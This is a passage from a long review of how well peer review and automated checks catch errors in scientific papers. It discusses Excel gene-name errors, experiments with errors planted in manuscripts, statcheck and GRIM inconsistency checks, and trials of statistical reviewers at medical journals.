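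Excel converts some gene names to dates or numbers, a problem biologists have known about since at least 2004, when a paper in *BMC Bioinformatics* described it. Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016), in *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, later measured how common it was. They wrote scripts to search the Excel files that accompanied papers in 18 journals from 2005 to 2015 and opened every suspect file to confirm the errors. Of 3,597 papers with lists of genes in Excel, 704 (19.6%) had at least one converted name. In *BMC Bioinformatics*, the figure was 13.8%.

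A referee can easily find these errors by copying the column of names into a new sheet and sorting it, which puts the converted names at the top. In several files the errors were in the first few lines, and Ziemann and colleagues take this as a sign that nobody had properly reviewed the files before publication. Many referees probably read the paper without opening the attachments.

The errors usually do little damage to the paper itself and mainly affect people who reuse its gene lists. Most of the affected files also contained other information, such as accession numbers, from which a reader could work out the original gene name, but 166 of the 987 did not. Some scientists have argued that the errors hardly matter to a paper's conclusions. Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021) reply in *Gene name errors* that they are a symptom of a larger problem, because spreadsheets let errors into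 large files without warning.

Abeysooriya and colleagues had expected the problem to shrink after the publicity in 2016. They screened 166,139 genomics articles published from 2014 to 2020 and found converted gene names in 3,436 of the 11,117 that had gene lists in Excel, or 30.9%. (One passage in their paper gives the number screened as 116,139, a typing error that also passed review.) The yearly share stayed between 28% and 33% and did not fall after 2016.

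The rise from 19.6% to 30.9% doesn't necessarily mean that authors or referees had become more careless, because the second survey covered many more journals and its scripts caught an error that the earlier ones missed, names that had turned into five-digit numbers. Files with this error made up 15.7% of the affected files in a subset that the researchers classified. If the same share of affected articles had only this kind of error, leaving them out would reduce the 30.9% to about 26%, so the new scripts probably explain less than half of the difference.

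Errors were more common in prestigious journals, affecting 53% of articles in *Cell* and 44% in *Nature*, against 7% in *Frontiers in Plant Science*. Abeysooriya and colleagues suspect that papers in the leading journals come with more and longer gene lists. They did not test this, but it could explain the difference even if the refereeing was no worse. The species also matters, since they found errors in 31% of articles with human gene lists but 15% of those on thale cress, a plant that geneticists often study.

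The committee that names human genes eventually changed the names. SEPT1 is now SEPTIN1, and MARCH1 is MARCHF1. Abeysooriya and colleagues still found 1,544 gene names that Excel would convert, across 104 groups of organisms. Other names are at risk only in certain languages. For example, AGO2 can become 2 August where the month is called "agosto". To test *Gene Updater*, a web tool that restores converted names, its developers collected files that a set of journals had published in June 2022. They found date errors in 28 of the 81 files with gene names, or 35%. The sample is small and counts files instead of articles, but it gives no sign that the problem was disappearing.

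### Why famous failures give no rate

The first three cases show that a simple error can get past a bank's approval process or years of attention from economists, but not how often this happens. They are famous only because something went wrong, and newspapers don't report the formulas that a colleague corrects before the results go out. JPMorgan's reviewers might have missed half of the faulty formulas they checked or one in a hundred, and the reports about this one would be the same. Calculating a rate requires counting the errors that reviewers caught as well as those they missed.

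Famous errors also differ from most errors because they usually change an important number and are easy for outsiders to understand. Herndon's critique attracted worldwide attention because the original paper was so influential, and the same slip in an obscure paper might never have been noticed. Even in that paper, the well-known formula error had less effect than the choices about which years to include and how to average them. Someone who learned about errors only from such cases would probably overestimate the share that are spreadsheet slips rather than mistakes in reasoning.

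The gene name surveys can give an error rate because the researchers screened every article that met their criteria, whether or not anyone had complained about it. Researchers who re-run published code can count errors in a similar way. But the 30.9% covers only errors that reached publication, so it can't show what share of errors referees catch. To measure that, someone would have to plant converted gene names in supplementary files, send the files to referees and count how many of the names they flag.

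## Experiments with errors planted in journal manuscripts

Medical journals have tested their own referees by planting errors in manuscripts. The referees did worse than people who inspect spreadsheets, each finding on average about a third of the serious errors or fewer.

### What a referee receives

A journal considering a paper usually sends the manuscript to two or three researchers in the field, who write comments for the editor and the authors and recommend accepting, revising or rejecting it. Some medical journals also ask a specialist statistician to review it. Referees get the text, tables and figures but seldom the data or the code. *(Errors in statistical tests)3* points out that they therefore cannot check the most important parts of the analysis, and realistically wouldn't have time to.

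One of its examples is a misprinted relative risk, which compares how often two groups fall ill. If 1.07 becomes 1.70, a 7% higher risk turns into a 70% higher one. A referee reading the table can't spot the swapped digits unless another number in the paper contradicts them. According to the article, a study's main result probably gets enough scrutiny to prevent such a misprint. But a typical study reports dozens of these estimates, and someone may later use any of them in a policy analysis.

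*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pools trials of ways to improve refereeing. It reports that in a trial at the BMJ, a general medical journal, reviewers took an average of 109 minutes per review without training and 117 minutes with it. That is enough time to read a paper closely, but not to redo its analysis.

The experiments therefore test referees on errors visible in a manuscript, such as an unsound method or two inconsistent numbers. They provide little evidence about mistakes in files that referees don't see, like the one in Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet.

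### How many errors referees find

In 1998, Baxt and colleagues reported an experiment in which referees for the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* read a manuscript with ten major errors. The referees missed two thirds of the errors.

Fiona Godlee and two colleagues published a similar experiment at the BMJ the same year. They took a paper that the journal was about to publish, inserted eight errors and sent it to 420 potential reviewers, of whom 221 returned a report. On average, the reviewers commented on two of the eight errors. No reviewer found more than five, and 16% found none.

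Godlee and her colleagues also varied whether reviewers knew who had written the paper and whether they had to sign their reports. Neither made a detectable difference to the number of errors reviewers found, which averaged from 1.7 to 2.1 across the groups. Reviewers who didn't know the authors' names seemed less likely to recommend rejection, but the evidence for this is borderline.

*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), the largest of the three experiments, tested whether training helps reviewers. The researchers took three published reports of randomised trials, removed the authors' names, changed the titles and put nine major and five minor errors into each. The trials concerned medical records and communication, which are relevant to every branch of medicine, so reviewers did not need specialist knowledge. All the reviewers read the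 first paper untrained. One group then attended a day's workshop, another received a training package to study at home, and a third received no training. Reviewers received the second paper two to three months later and the third paper about six months after that.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that the 607 reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper (29%), 2.71 in the second (30%) and 3.0 in the third (33%). These rates are about half the 60% average for people checking spreadsheets, but within the 20% to 40% that Panko gives for one person inspecting program code.

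The number of errors reviewers found varied more than chance would explain. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on peer review and predatory publishers, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors around the average of 2.58. If every reviewer had the same 29% chance of finding each error, independently of the other errors, the standard deviation would be about 1.4. Some reviewers were evidently better at finding errors, or more thorough in listing them.

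The averages may also overstate how well the journal's reviewers as a whole detect errors. Only 48% of the reviewers Schroter and colleagues assessed were eligible and agreed to take part. Reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer major errors in it than those who continued (2.11 against 2.67).

The reviewers knew that the papers were part of a study, which may have made them more careful or less so. A few searched the literature and found that the papers came from published articles. Some of these reviewers assumed the papers must be good, while others guessed that someone had tampered with them and looked harder.

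### Which errors they find, and what training changes

In all three papers, reviewers found biased randomisation more often than any other error. In a randomised trial, chance alone should decide who receives the treatment. If staff can influence the choice, they may give the treatment to healthier patients, making it look better than it is. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection noticed this problem, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Schroter and colleagues warn editors against relying on reviewers, particularly to find errors that concern the context of a study.

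These figures imply that about half of all the reviewers found the biased randomisation in the first paper. If so, reviewers had on average only about a one in four chance of finding each of the other eight major errors.

Training raised the share of major errors that reviewers found, at least for a while:

| | No training | Home study | Workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second paper | 24% | 35% | 33% |
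| Third paper | 30% | 37% | 35% |

On the second paper, trained reviewers found about one more error than untained ones. Schroter and colleagues call the effect slight, which understates it a little, since untrained reviewers found only about two errors. Still, the trained reviewers missed about two thirds of the errors. By the third paper the gap had narrowed, and it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for each group's starting point and for multiple comparisons. Of the workshop participants who gave an opinion, 81% expected their reviews to improve.

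Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection. For the second paper, 92% of the home-study group and 84% of the workshop group did so, compared with 76% of the untrained group. All the papers deserved rejection, so training may have improved reviewers' judgement, but it may also have made them readier to find fault with any paper. Schroter and colleagues could not distinguish these explanations because they counted only the planted errors and did not include a sound paper, which left them without a false alarm rate.

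### Whether referees stop once a paper is beyond saving

Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, argues in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that these counts understate what referees see. She had reviewed a BMJ paper with eight planted errors, without knowing that it was part of an experiment. She told the editors that the paper was unpublishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if they wanted a fuller list. They never asked for one. She is sure that many other reviewers would also "fire a quick paragraph to hole the paper below the waterline" before going back to other work. (Her description fits Godlee's experiment, although the letter repeats a former editor's figure of 300 reviewers instead of 420.)

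Schroter and colleagues accept that some of their reviewers may also have stopped early, but their results provide some evidence that this was not the main cause of the low counts. Reviewers who did not recommend rejection listed fewer errors than those who did. If early stopping were the main cause, they should have listed more, because a reviewer who thinks a paper may be publishable has good reason to list everything that needs fixing.

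Many reviewers did not recommend rejection. On the first paper, this was true of 30% of those who stayed in the study and 42% of those who left after one review. On the later papers, it was true of about a quarter of the untrained reviewers. Most of the reviewers who did not recommend rejection failed to mention even the biased randomisation. They probably missed it, since they had no obvious reason to leave it out.

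One weakness of the comparison is that reviewers who notice more errors are more likely to reject a paper. Those who rejected the papers may well have seen more errors than they wrote down. But two other results suggest that few of them behaved as Greenhalgh did. They spent an average of nearly two hours on a review, much longer than it takes to write a quick paragraph. And the trained groups, who rejected papers more often, listed more errors than the untrained group.

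Greenhalgh's objection matters more for judging referees' skill than for predicting how many errors survive, because authors can't correct a fault that a referee noticed but left out of the report. If they send the rejected paper to another journal, the fault will probably still be in it.

Her stronger point is that a referee's job is more to judge a paper than to spot errors. Most of Schroter's reviewers reached the right verdict despite missing most of the errors. Reaching the right verdict is easier than finding most of the errors, because one serious error may be enough to reject a paper. A reviewer with a 29% chance of finding each of nine major errors has a 95% chance of finding at least one, assuming independence.

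But as Schroter and colleagues say, the BMJ would not usually send its reviewers such poor papers. If a paper has only one major error, the same reviewer has a 29% chance of finding it, with no other major errors to arouse suspicion. If three such reviewers worked independently, the chance that at least one would find it is 64%, but much lower if the error is hard to spot.

### Searching a published trial for contradictions

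Early stopping is a less likely explanation when readers only have to list faults, without giving a verdict. Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, gave readers this task with a published report on a stem cell treatment for heart failure. They planted no errors in the report, which already contained dozens of discrepancies. They defined a discrepancy as two or more statements or results that cannot all be true.

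Some of the discrepancies could be found with simple arithmetic. The report gave 18.1% as the share of 200 patients who had a certain condition, but each patient is 0.5% of the group, so the share could not fall between 18.0% and 18.5%. It gave the change from 1,546 to 1,539 as −29.3 instead of −7. Elsewhere, patients appeared to attend check-ups after they had died or dropped out.

A discrepancy shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the cause. The odd percentage might mean only that data were missing for a few patients and the authors forgot to say so.

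Cole and colleagues asked 260 people in seven countries, from medical students to professors, to look for discrepancies in the report's tables and figures. The researchers already knew of 37, and the readers found two more. The average reader missed 95.3% of these 39, and 62% of readers found none. Readers most often noticed a significant difference between the treatment and control groups' heart function at the start of the study, but 82% missed it. None of the 260 noticed that the figures implied a patient with a score of −24.8 on a heart failure severity scale that starts at 1.

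Referees would probably find more than the 4.7% of discrepancies that these readers found. Half the readers were medical students, and the median reading time, among those who recorded it, was 20 minutes. Only 30% of readers described looking for discrepancies in both of the report's first two tables. Despite their instructions, many had instead looked for conclusions or compared the two groups of patients. Readers who had published research and who spent at least the median time did better, but they still found only 11.5%. Generous scoring may have raised both percentages, because a reader who pointed out several discrepancies of one type in a table got credit for all the discrepancies of that type in the table.

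Readers varied widely in how many discrepancies they noticed, and some discrepancies were noticed much more often than others. If every reader had had a 4.7% chance of noticing each discrepancy, independently of the rest, about 15% of readers would have found none. In fact, 62% found none, while one reader found 26. On the same assumption, the chance that all 260 readers would miss a particular discrepancy is about four in a million, yet they all missed the impossible patient. Even a large group of reviewers can't be relied on to find an error that hardly anyone thinks to look for.

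The report had been reviewed far more than most papers. It had passed peer review, and after critics complained, the journal re-evaluated it, reviewed its statistics again and cleared it. The editors knew about the discrepancies by then but failed to tell readers about them, though they did disclose that another publication partly duplicated the report. When Cole and colleagues showed the discrepancies to their own readers, 49% of those who answered thought the report's conclusion was incorrect and 22% thought it was correct.

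Referees caught a mistake in Cole and colleagues' own paper. The researchers had at first counted cases in which the report omitted the asterisk from a statistically significant result. The referees pointed out that most of these cases did not meet the researchers' own strict definition of a discrepancy, and the researchers removed them from the analysis. A referee can find this kind of problem by reading closely, without any data.

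### When the same paper reports a different result

Referees may also look less hard for errors when a paper reports a positive result. Emerson and colleagues (2010) prepared two versions of a report on a randomised trial, identical except that one reported a positive main finding and the other no difference between the groups. They tested these on 210 reviewers from two orthopaedic journals. According to *Positive-outcome bias in peer review*, a summary from the European Association of Science Editors, the reviewers found more errors in the version that reported no difference. They also rated the methods higher in the positive version, although the methods sections were the same, and were more likely to recommend publishing it.

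The trial's result does not affect whether its methods are sound, so the reviewers must have looked harder for errors when the result disappointed them, or been more willing to report the errors they saw.

A difference like this affects which errors survive review. Suppose, using invented numbers, that referees find 40% of the errors in papers that report no effect and 20% in papers that report one. If each paper starts with five errors, those reporting no effect will have three left and those reporting an effect will have four. Papers with positive findings would then be less reliable, even if both kinds were prepared with equal care.

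*The effect of manuscript characteristics on quality assessment of scientific manuscripts* reports a psychology study in which students and academics rated the quality of manuscripts from short descriptions. Statistical significance made no difference to the ratings, while a larger sample raised them slightly. The result for significance is at odds with the higher marks that Emerson's reviewers gave to the positive version's methods. It doesn't contradict the finding about errors in Emerson's study, since the participants in the psychology study rated quality and did not have a full manuscript to search.

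## Statistical reporting errors in published papers

Some errors appear in a paper as two numbers that cannot both be right. The people who searched a stem cell trial for such contradictions missed nearly all of them, but a computer can find many contradictions using only arithmetic. Researchers have checked tens of thousands of papers this way that had already passed peer review.

### Recomputing a p-value

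Psychologists usually report a statistical test in a standard format, such as "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05". The t value shows how large a difference is relative to the random variation in the data. The number in brackets is the degrees of freedom, which depends on how many people took part. The p-value is the probability of a t value at least this far from zero if there were no real difference. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below .05. The t value and the degrees of freedom determine the p-value, so a reader can check it without the data.

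*The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a result printed as "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05". With 28 degrees of freedom, a t value of 2.0 gives a p-value of .055, which seems to contradict the printed "p < .05". The result could still be correct, because t may have been rounded from any value between 1.95 and 2.05, and p falls from .0613 to .0498 over that range. If t were printed as 2.00, its true value would lie between 1.995 and 2.005 and p would be about .055 throughout, so at least one of the three numbers (the degrees of freedom, t or p) would have to be wrong.

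Nuijten and Sacha Epskamp wrote a free program called statcheck that does this automatically. It converts an article to plain text, searches for results in American Psychological Association (APA) format, recalculates each p-value and compares it with the printed one. A mismatch counts as an inconsistency, or as a gross inconsistency if the two values fall on opposite sides of .05, which could change the paper's conclusion.

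An inconsistency doesn't show which number is wrong. If an author types "F(2,56) = 1.203, p < .001" when the F value (another test statistic) was 12.03, statcheck will report a gross inconsistency although the p-value is right.

### Impossible averages

The GRIM (granularity-related inconsistency of means) test, which Brown and Heathers published in 2017, checks averages instead of p-values. *Tools of the data detective* gives the example of 25 people who rate their mood in whole numbers from 1 to 7, with a reported mean of 6.98. Multiplying by 25 gives a total of 174.5, but whole numbers can't add up to that. The nearest possible totals, 174 and 175, give means of 6.96 and 7.00, so 6.98 is impossible.

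The test works best on small samples. With 25 people, possible means are 0.04 apart, so only 25 of the 100 two-digit endings can occur, and a wrong mean with random decimals has a 75% chance of failing the test. With 80 people, the chance is 20%. With 100 or more, every mean with two decimals is possible, so the test cannot detect any errors.

GRIM can also wrongly flag a mean when the person applying it misunderstands the data. If each person's score were the average of two questions, possible means would be 0.02 apart, and 6.98 would be one of them. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) collects misuses of the test, some from PubPeer, a website where scientists comment on published papers.

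### How common the errors are

Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on eight psychology journals. Etemady and Roettger (2025), in *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental linguistics*, did the same for thirteen linguistics journals and got very similar results:

| | Psychology, 1985–2013 | Linguistics, 2000–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Articles with results that statcheck could read | 16,695 | 6,268 |
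| Results checked | 258,105 | 82,991 |
| Inconsistent results | 9.7% | 12.6% |
| Grossly inconsistent results | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Articles with an inconsistency | 49.6% | 49% |
| Articles with a gross inconsistency | 12.9% | 12% |

These are surviving errors, so they don't give a detection rate.

The share of articles with an error depends heavily on how many results each article reports. The *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* had one of the lowest rates of inconsistencies per result, but its articles contained so many tests that it had the highest share of articles with at least one inconsistency, at 57.6%.

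Errors also seem to cluster in certain articles. The psychology articles reported about 15 results on average. If inconsistencies occurred at random in 9.7% of results, 78% of articles with 15 results would contain at least one. About half of all the articles did. Many articles report fewer than 15 results, which explains some of the gap, but some authors probably also make the same mistake repeatedly.

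Other fields have somewhat lower rates. *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental philosophy* reports inconsistencies in 39% of 173 articles. *statcheck* (Nuijten and Polanin, 2020) reports them in 39% of 87 meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies.

It isn't clear why authors make these errors. *Comparing the prevalence of statistical reporting inconsistencies in COVID-19 preprints* reports no difference in the prevalence of inconsistencies between papers on COVID-19, which scientists often wrote under pressure, and comparable papers on other subjects, so haste may not be the cause.

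### Errors that favour significant results

In the psychology survey, 1.56% of results reported as significant were grossly inconsistent, compared with 0.97% of those reported as nonsignificant. Since most results were reported as significant, roughly six in seven gross inconsistencies involved a result reported as significant whose recalculated p-value was not significant. In linguistics, 68% of gross inconsistencies were of this kind.

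Some authors may round p-values down on purpose. In a survey that Nuijten and colleagues cite, about one in five psychologists admitted to doing this. Authors may also check disappointing results more carefully than welcome ones, and Emerson's experiment suggests that referees may too.

But typing mistakes could produce much of this pattern without any bias. Most published results are significant, and if an author drops a digit from the F value of one of them, the recalculated p-value may no longer be significant. The author then seems to have claimed too much, as in the example of 1.203.

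Etemady and Roettger tried to separate typing mistakes from errors that matter by reading how authors interpreted the results in 164 of the gross inconsistencies. The interpretation was clear in 155 cases. In 23 of these, it matched the recalculated p-value, which suggests that the printed p-value was just a typing mistake. In the other 132 (85%), it matched the printed p-value, and Etemady and Roettger count these as true errors that could affect a paper's claims. The 132 is better read as an upper limit, because it would also include cases where the printed p-value was correct and the F value was mistyped.

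### Journals that adopted statcheck

*Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline* (Nuijten and Wicherts, 2024) tested whether journals can prevent these errors by using the program during peer review. It compared two journals that had started using it, *Psychological Science* and the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, with two similar journals that had not. The comparison covered more than 7,000 articles and 147,000 statistics from before and after the change.

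Both inconsistencies and gross inconsistencies fell "considerably" more steeply at the journals that used statcheck. The study's summary doesn't give the difference as a percentage, so it doesn't show how many errors the program prevented.

Nature's *‘Spell-Checker for Statistics’ Reduces Errors in the Psychology Literature* states the result more strongly than the study design allows. Nuijten and Wicherts call the result "preliminary support" because the journals chose whether to adopt the program. Editors who adopt it may tighten other rules at the same time, and more careful authors may prefer to submit to those journals.

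The two groups of journals also differed from the start. In the earlier survey of eight journals, *Psychological Science* had the lowest share of articles with a gross inconsistency (6.5%), and the two comparison journals had the highest shares with any inconsistency.

A further problem is that Nuijten and Wicherts measured the errors with the same kind of check that the journals were using. An author who learns that a p-value doesn't match its t value can make them agree by changing the p-value, even if the error was in the t value. The paper would then pass the check with an error still in it. Even so, measured errors fell faster than at the comparison journals, as one would expect if the program helped, and telling authors about mismatches very likely removes some of them.

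### How accurate statcheck is

Critics have two main complaints about statcheck: it flags some correct results, and it misses many results altogether.

Thomas Schmidt, a professor of experimental psychology, made the first complaint in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016). Researchers who run many tests will get some significant results by chance, so they often correct for this by multiplying each p-value by the number of tests. With five tests, a p-value of .01 becomes .05. The t value stays the same, so statcheck reports a mismatch even though the correction was appropriate. If researchers fail to make a correction they should have made, the numbers match and statcheck reports no problem.

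The complaint mattered because people were posting statcheck's results on PubPeer. In a letter that cites Schmidt's work, the German Psychological Society (DGP, 2016) warned that a public flag could damage researchers even if it later proved false. In *Statcheck response* (2016), the program's defenders replied that they had clearly described its shortcomings and that researchers whose papers were flagged were free to comment.

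Nuijten and colleagues, who developed statcheck, first argued that statistical corrections were too rare to matter, since only 0.3% of the articles in their survey contained the word "Bonferroni", a common correction. In *The validity of the tool “statcheck” in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017), they accepted that corrections were more common than they had estimated, but found that these did not explain the high error rates.

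The large survey's headline figures, that half of articles contain an inconsistency and one in eight a gross one, do not seem to be products of the software. Researchers who checked 49 articles by hand found an inconsistency in 53% of them and a gross one in 14%. But the survey's rate for individual results may be well above the true one. In the same 49 articles, statcheck flagged 56 results (7.2%) as inconsistent, while the hand checks found inconsistencies in 4.3%. Of the 56, 11 involved corrections and another 11 were p-values printed as ".000", which statcheck counts as wrong because a p-value can't be exactly zero, but which the people checking by hand had accepted. Without these 22 results, statcheck's rate would fall to 4.4%.

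The second complaint is harder to answer. In *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, Böschen (2024) tested the program on 187 short texts containing invented results. It missed results that had a semicolon instead of a comma, degrees of freedom in square brackets, or an effect size between the test statistic and the p-value. It also treated many unfamiliar statistics, including R² (a measure of how well a model fits), as chi-square tests and calculated meaningless p-values for them. These tests show how the program can fail but not how often it does on real papers. Böschen also developed a rival program.

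LSE Impact Blog's *statcheck* (2018) estimates that the tool detects roughly 60% of results. Most of those it misses are in tables or have extra numbers in the middle. The developers acknowledge these omissions but argue that they shouldn't distort the surveys, because inconsistencies seem to be about as common in the results statcheck can't read. That is a good defence of the surveys, but statcheck could still miss an author's error in a table.

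Much of the disagreement over statcheck's accuracy comes from whether the detection rate covers all the inconsistencies in a paper or only those in the results the program reads. Nuijten and Polanin report that statcheck detects between 85.3% and 100% of inconsistencies, depending on its settings, while Böschen cites 52%, which Schmidt calculated from the same evaluation. If the program reads 60% of results and detects 85% to 100% of the inconsistencies in those, it will find 51% to 60% of all the inconsistencies in a paper. Both figures can therefore be right, but the lower one is the relevant one for someone relying on statcheck to check a whole paper.

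Nuijten and Polanin also give an overall accuracy of 96.2% to 99.9%, but if 4.3% of results are inconsistent, a program that never flagged anything would be right 95.7% of the time. The false alarm rate, which they put at 0% to 4%, is more informative. At 4%, there would be nearly as many false alarms as inconsistencies, so someone should read each flagged result before calling it an error.

Newer programs can read results in more formats. *Extraction of tabulated statistical results with tableParser* (2026) describes a program that checks results in tables. In a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, Pleunes used AI to extract results in other formats. Pleunes's program detected 98.4% of the results in a subset of articles whose web versions contained all their results.

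### What the errors reveal about the analysis

Böschen thinks most inconsistencies arise when people copy numbers from statistical software into a manuscript. If so, the analysis behind a flagged result may be sound. But researchers often use published t and F values to calculate effect sizes for meta-analyses, and a mistyped value will make the effect size calculated from it wrong.

An analysis can also be wrong when its reported numbers are consistent. If an economist left five countries out of a calculation, as Reinhart and Rogoff did, the reported t value, degrees of freedom and p-value could still agree exactly, because the software would have calculated all three from the same incomplete data. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) points out that these checks test only whether the reported numbers are consistent with each other.

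Etemady and Roettger ask how many hidden errors the analyses must contain if so many errors are visible in the papers. Their survey can't show this, because copying a number correctly and analysing data correctly are different tasks. It does show that authors and referees often miss errors they could find in seconds with a free program, so there is little reason to expect them to catch errors that are harder to see.

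Etemady and Roettger recommend that authors write the paper and the analysis code in a single document, so that the software inserts each result into the text. This would prevent copying errors but not errors in the analysis itself. Someone has to examine the data and code to find those, and re-running the code can also reveal copying errors.

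## Adding a statistical reviewer at medical journals

Some medical journals use statistical reviewers, who normally see the same text and tables as the other referees but may recognise an unsuitable method that a doctor would accept. In a trial at a Spanish journal, papers improved more when a statistical reviewer was involved, but the researchers rated how well the papers reported the work and did not count errors.

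### What a statistical reviewer looks for

In 1997 the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* began sending every research article to one of two methodology and statistical reviewers, as well as to its regular referees. *The use of dedicated methodology and statistical reviewers for peer review* (Day, Schriger and colleagues, 2002) classified the comments in a sample of these reviews. Forty-five percent of the regular referees' comments had nothing to do with methodology or statistics. The two specialists commented most often on how authors presented their results, then on methods.

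In *Statistical reviewing for a medical journal*, Bennett, Leary and colleagues (2026) write that a statistical reviewer may point out an incorrect test, recommend a better analysis, ask for additional analyses or question the study's design. They add that some may even detect fraud by noticing data that look unusual or "too perfect".

Only some of this strictly counts as catching errors, because a recommended analysis may just replace one defensible choice with another. Day and colleagues also found that specialists and regular referees often contradicted each other about methods, so the editor has to decide who is right.

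### How many journals use one

Hardwicke and Goodman (2020), in *How often do leading biomedical journals use statistical experts*, surveyed 364 journals in 2017 and got usable answers from 107. Of these, 23% sent every article with data for statistical review, while 34% sent at most a tenth of such articles. In a similar 1998 survey, 33% of 114 journals sent every article. The drop could be due to chance or a different mix of journals, but the practice had not spread despite two decades of growing concern about unreliable research.

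The true figures are probably lower, because the survey covered leading journals and editors who use statistical review may have been more willing to answer. Hardwicke and Goodman cite another survey, of 30 dermatology editors, in which 24 rarely used statistical review.

Among the 36 journals that seldom used statistical review, 14 said their articles did not need it, nine lacked the money or the reviewers, and eight thought that ordinary referees or the editors already handled the statistics well enough. Experiments with planted errors give little support to that last view, because referees found at most about a third of the major errors.

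### The trials at *Medicina Clínica*

Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007), in *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, ran a randomised trial at *Medicina Clínica*, a weekly journal based in Barcelona. They assigned 129 manuscripts to four groups, and every manuscript went to two clinical referees. One group got nothing more, one also got a statistical reviewer, one got a reporting checklist for the referees, and one got both. The checklist set out what a paper should report, such as how patients were chosen. The researchers analysed 115 manuscripts, after losing 14 whose authors missed the revision deadline.

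Two evaluators scored each manuscript before and after review, without being told which group it was in. They rated 36 items from 1 to 5, so the total could range from 36 to 180. The items included study design, statistical methods, tables and writing style. The average score before review was 84.5, with especially low marks for explaining the sample size.

Manuscripts in the two groups without a statistical reviewer gained 4.5 and 4.7 points, and those in the two groups with one gained 9.1 and 11.3. Cobo and colleagues estimate that a statistical reviewer added 5.5 points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 6.7). The largest gains were in the items on statistical methods and clear reporting, about half a point each.

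That interval appears too narrow. The paper gives the standard deviation of the improvements as 6.4 points. With 55 manuscripts in the groups with a statistical reviewer and 60 in the others, the interval should be roughly 3.1 to 7.9. A secondary analysis in the paper, which allowed for the evaluators' guesses about who had reviewed each manuscript, gave an interval of 3.4 to 8.5, also about twice as wide as the main one. The effect is still clearly above zero, so the mistake, if it is one, does not change the conclusion.

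The gain may not have come from statistical expertise, because manuscripts with a statistical reviewer had three reviewers instead of two. Cobo and colleagues acknowledge that any third reviewer might have helped. A fairer test would have given the other groups a third clinical reviewer.

The checklist made no detectable difference. Its estimated effect was 0.9 points, with a published interval of −0.3 to 2.1 that seems too narrow for the same reason. The journal only enclosed the checklist with a letter and did not ask the referees whether they had used it, so the trial tested the effect of sending a checklist, which many referees may have ignored.

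In a second trial, *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review* (2011), Cobo, Cortés and colleagues made sure the guidelines were used by having a senior statistician check manuscripts against them and write to the authors about whatever was missing. A typical request was to give the dates of data collection or add a confidence interval. Of 92 manuscripts, 51 received this review in addition to the usual ones, and 41 received only the usual ones.

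The main outcome this time was a single rating of overall quality from 1 to 5. The additional review raised the average rating by 0.25 points, less than the 0.4 the researchers had hoped for. The interval ran from −0.05 to 0.54, so the trial did not firmly establish a benefit. With the additional review, 43% of manuscripts improved, compared with 20% without it.

*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combines the 2007 trial with a smaller one and concludes that adding a statistical reviewer improves manuscripts. The pooled effect is 0.58 standard deviations, with an interval of 0.19 to 0.98. Both trials took place at the same mid-ranking journal, so the effect could be different elsewhere.

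A more recent trial, *Improving peer review of systematic reviews* (2025), tested another kind of specialist. Three BMJ journals invited a librarian or information specialist to review half of 400 manuscripts, all of them reviews that depend on a thorough search for earlier studies. Revised manuscripts in this group did not describe their searches detectably better, and their searches were no less prone to bias. But the journals rejected 98 manuscripts in this group and 70 in the other, so the specialists may have influenced editors more than authors.

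### What a quality score leaves out

The scale used at *Medicina Clínica* measures how well a paper reports the research, not how good the research is. If a statistician asks for a confidence interval and the authors add one, the score goes up, even if they calculated the interval from a file in which some patients appear twice. If the statistician spots a wrong number and the authors correct it, the score may stay the same, because the paper was just as clear before.

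The trials do not provide a detection rate or a false alarm rate, because nobody counted the errors in the manuscripts before review, the errors the statisticians found, or the sound analyses they told authors to change. The higher marks for statistical methods in 2007 may mean that authors replaced unsuitable methods, or only that they described the same methods better. Cobo and colleagues did not report what the statistical reviewers asked for.

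Rejected papers are also hard to assess, because they have no revised version to score. The journal rejected 16 of the 115 manuscripts in the 2007 trial. Cobo and colleagues tried different assumptions about the final quality of these papers and reached the same conclusions. Still, a score for improvement poorly measures the benefit of a statistician stopping a hopeless paper.

Editors and authors think highly of statistical review, but their opinions don't show how many errors it catches. Hardwicke and Goodman asked editors at the 71 journals that used it for more than a tenth of their articles how often it led to an important change, and 73% answered at least half the time. Stack, Ludwig and colleagues, in *Authors' Assessment of the Impact and Value of Statistical Review*, surveyed authors whose papers had appeared in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* from 2012 to 2016. Of the 337 who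 replied, 57% thought the process had improved their paper moderately or greatly. The survey excluded authors whose papers the journal had rejected.

### Beginners with a narrow task

Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, did measure detection rates, but for faults in reporting rather than errors in analysis. They took the first submitted versions of 119 randomised trial reports from 24 medical journals and recruited 119 early-career researchers, mostly physicians, who had never refereed a report of this kind. Each researcher took a short online course and checked one manuscript with a tool called COBPeer.

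The tool takes the user through eight topics that a trial report should cover, such as how the researchers assigned patients to treatments and what side effects occurred. For each topic it lists the details to look for, and the user must answer yes or no to each one.

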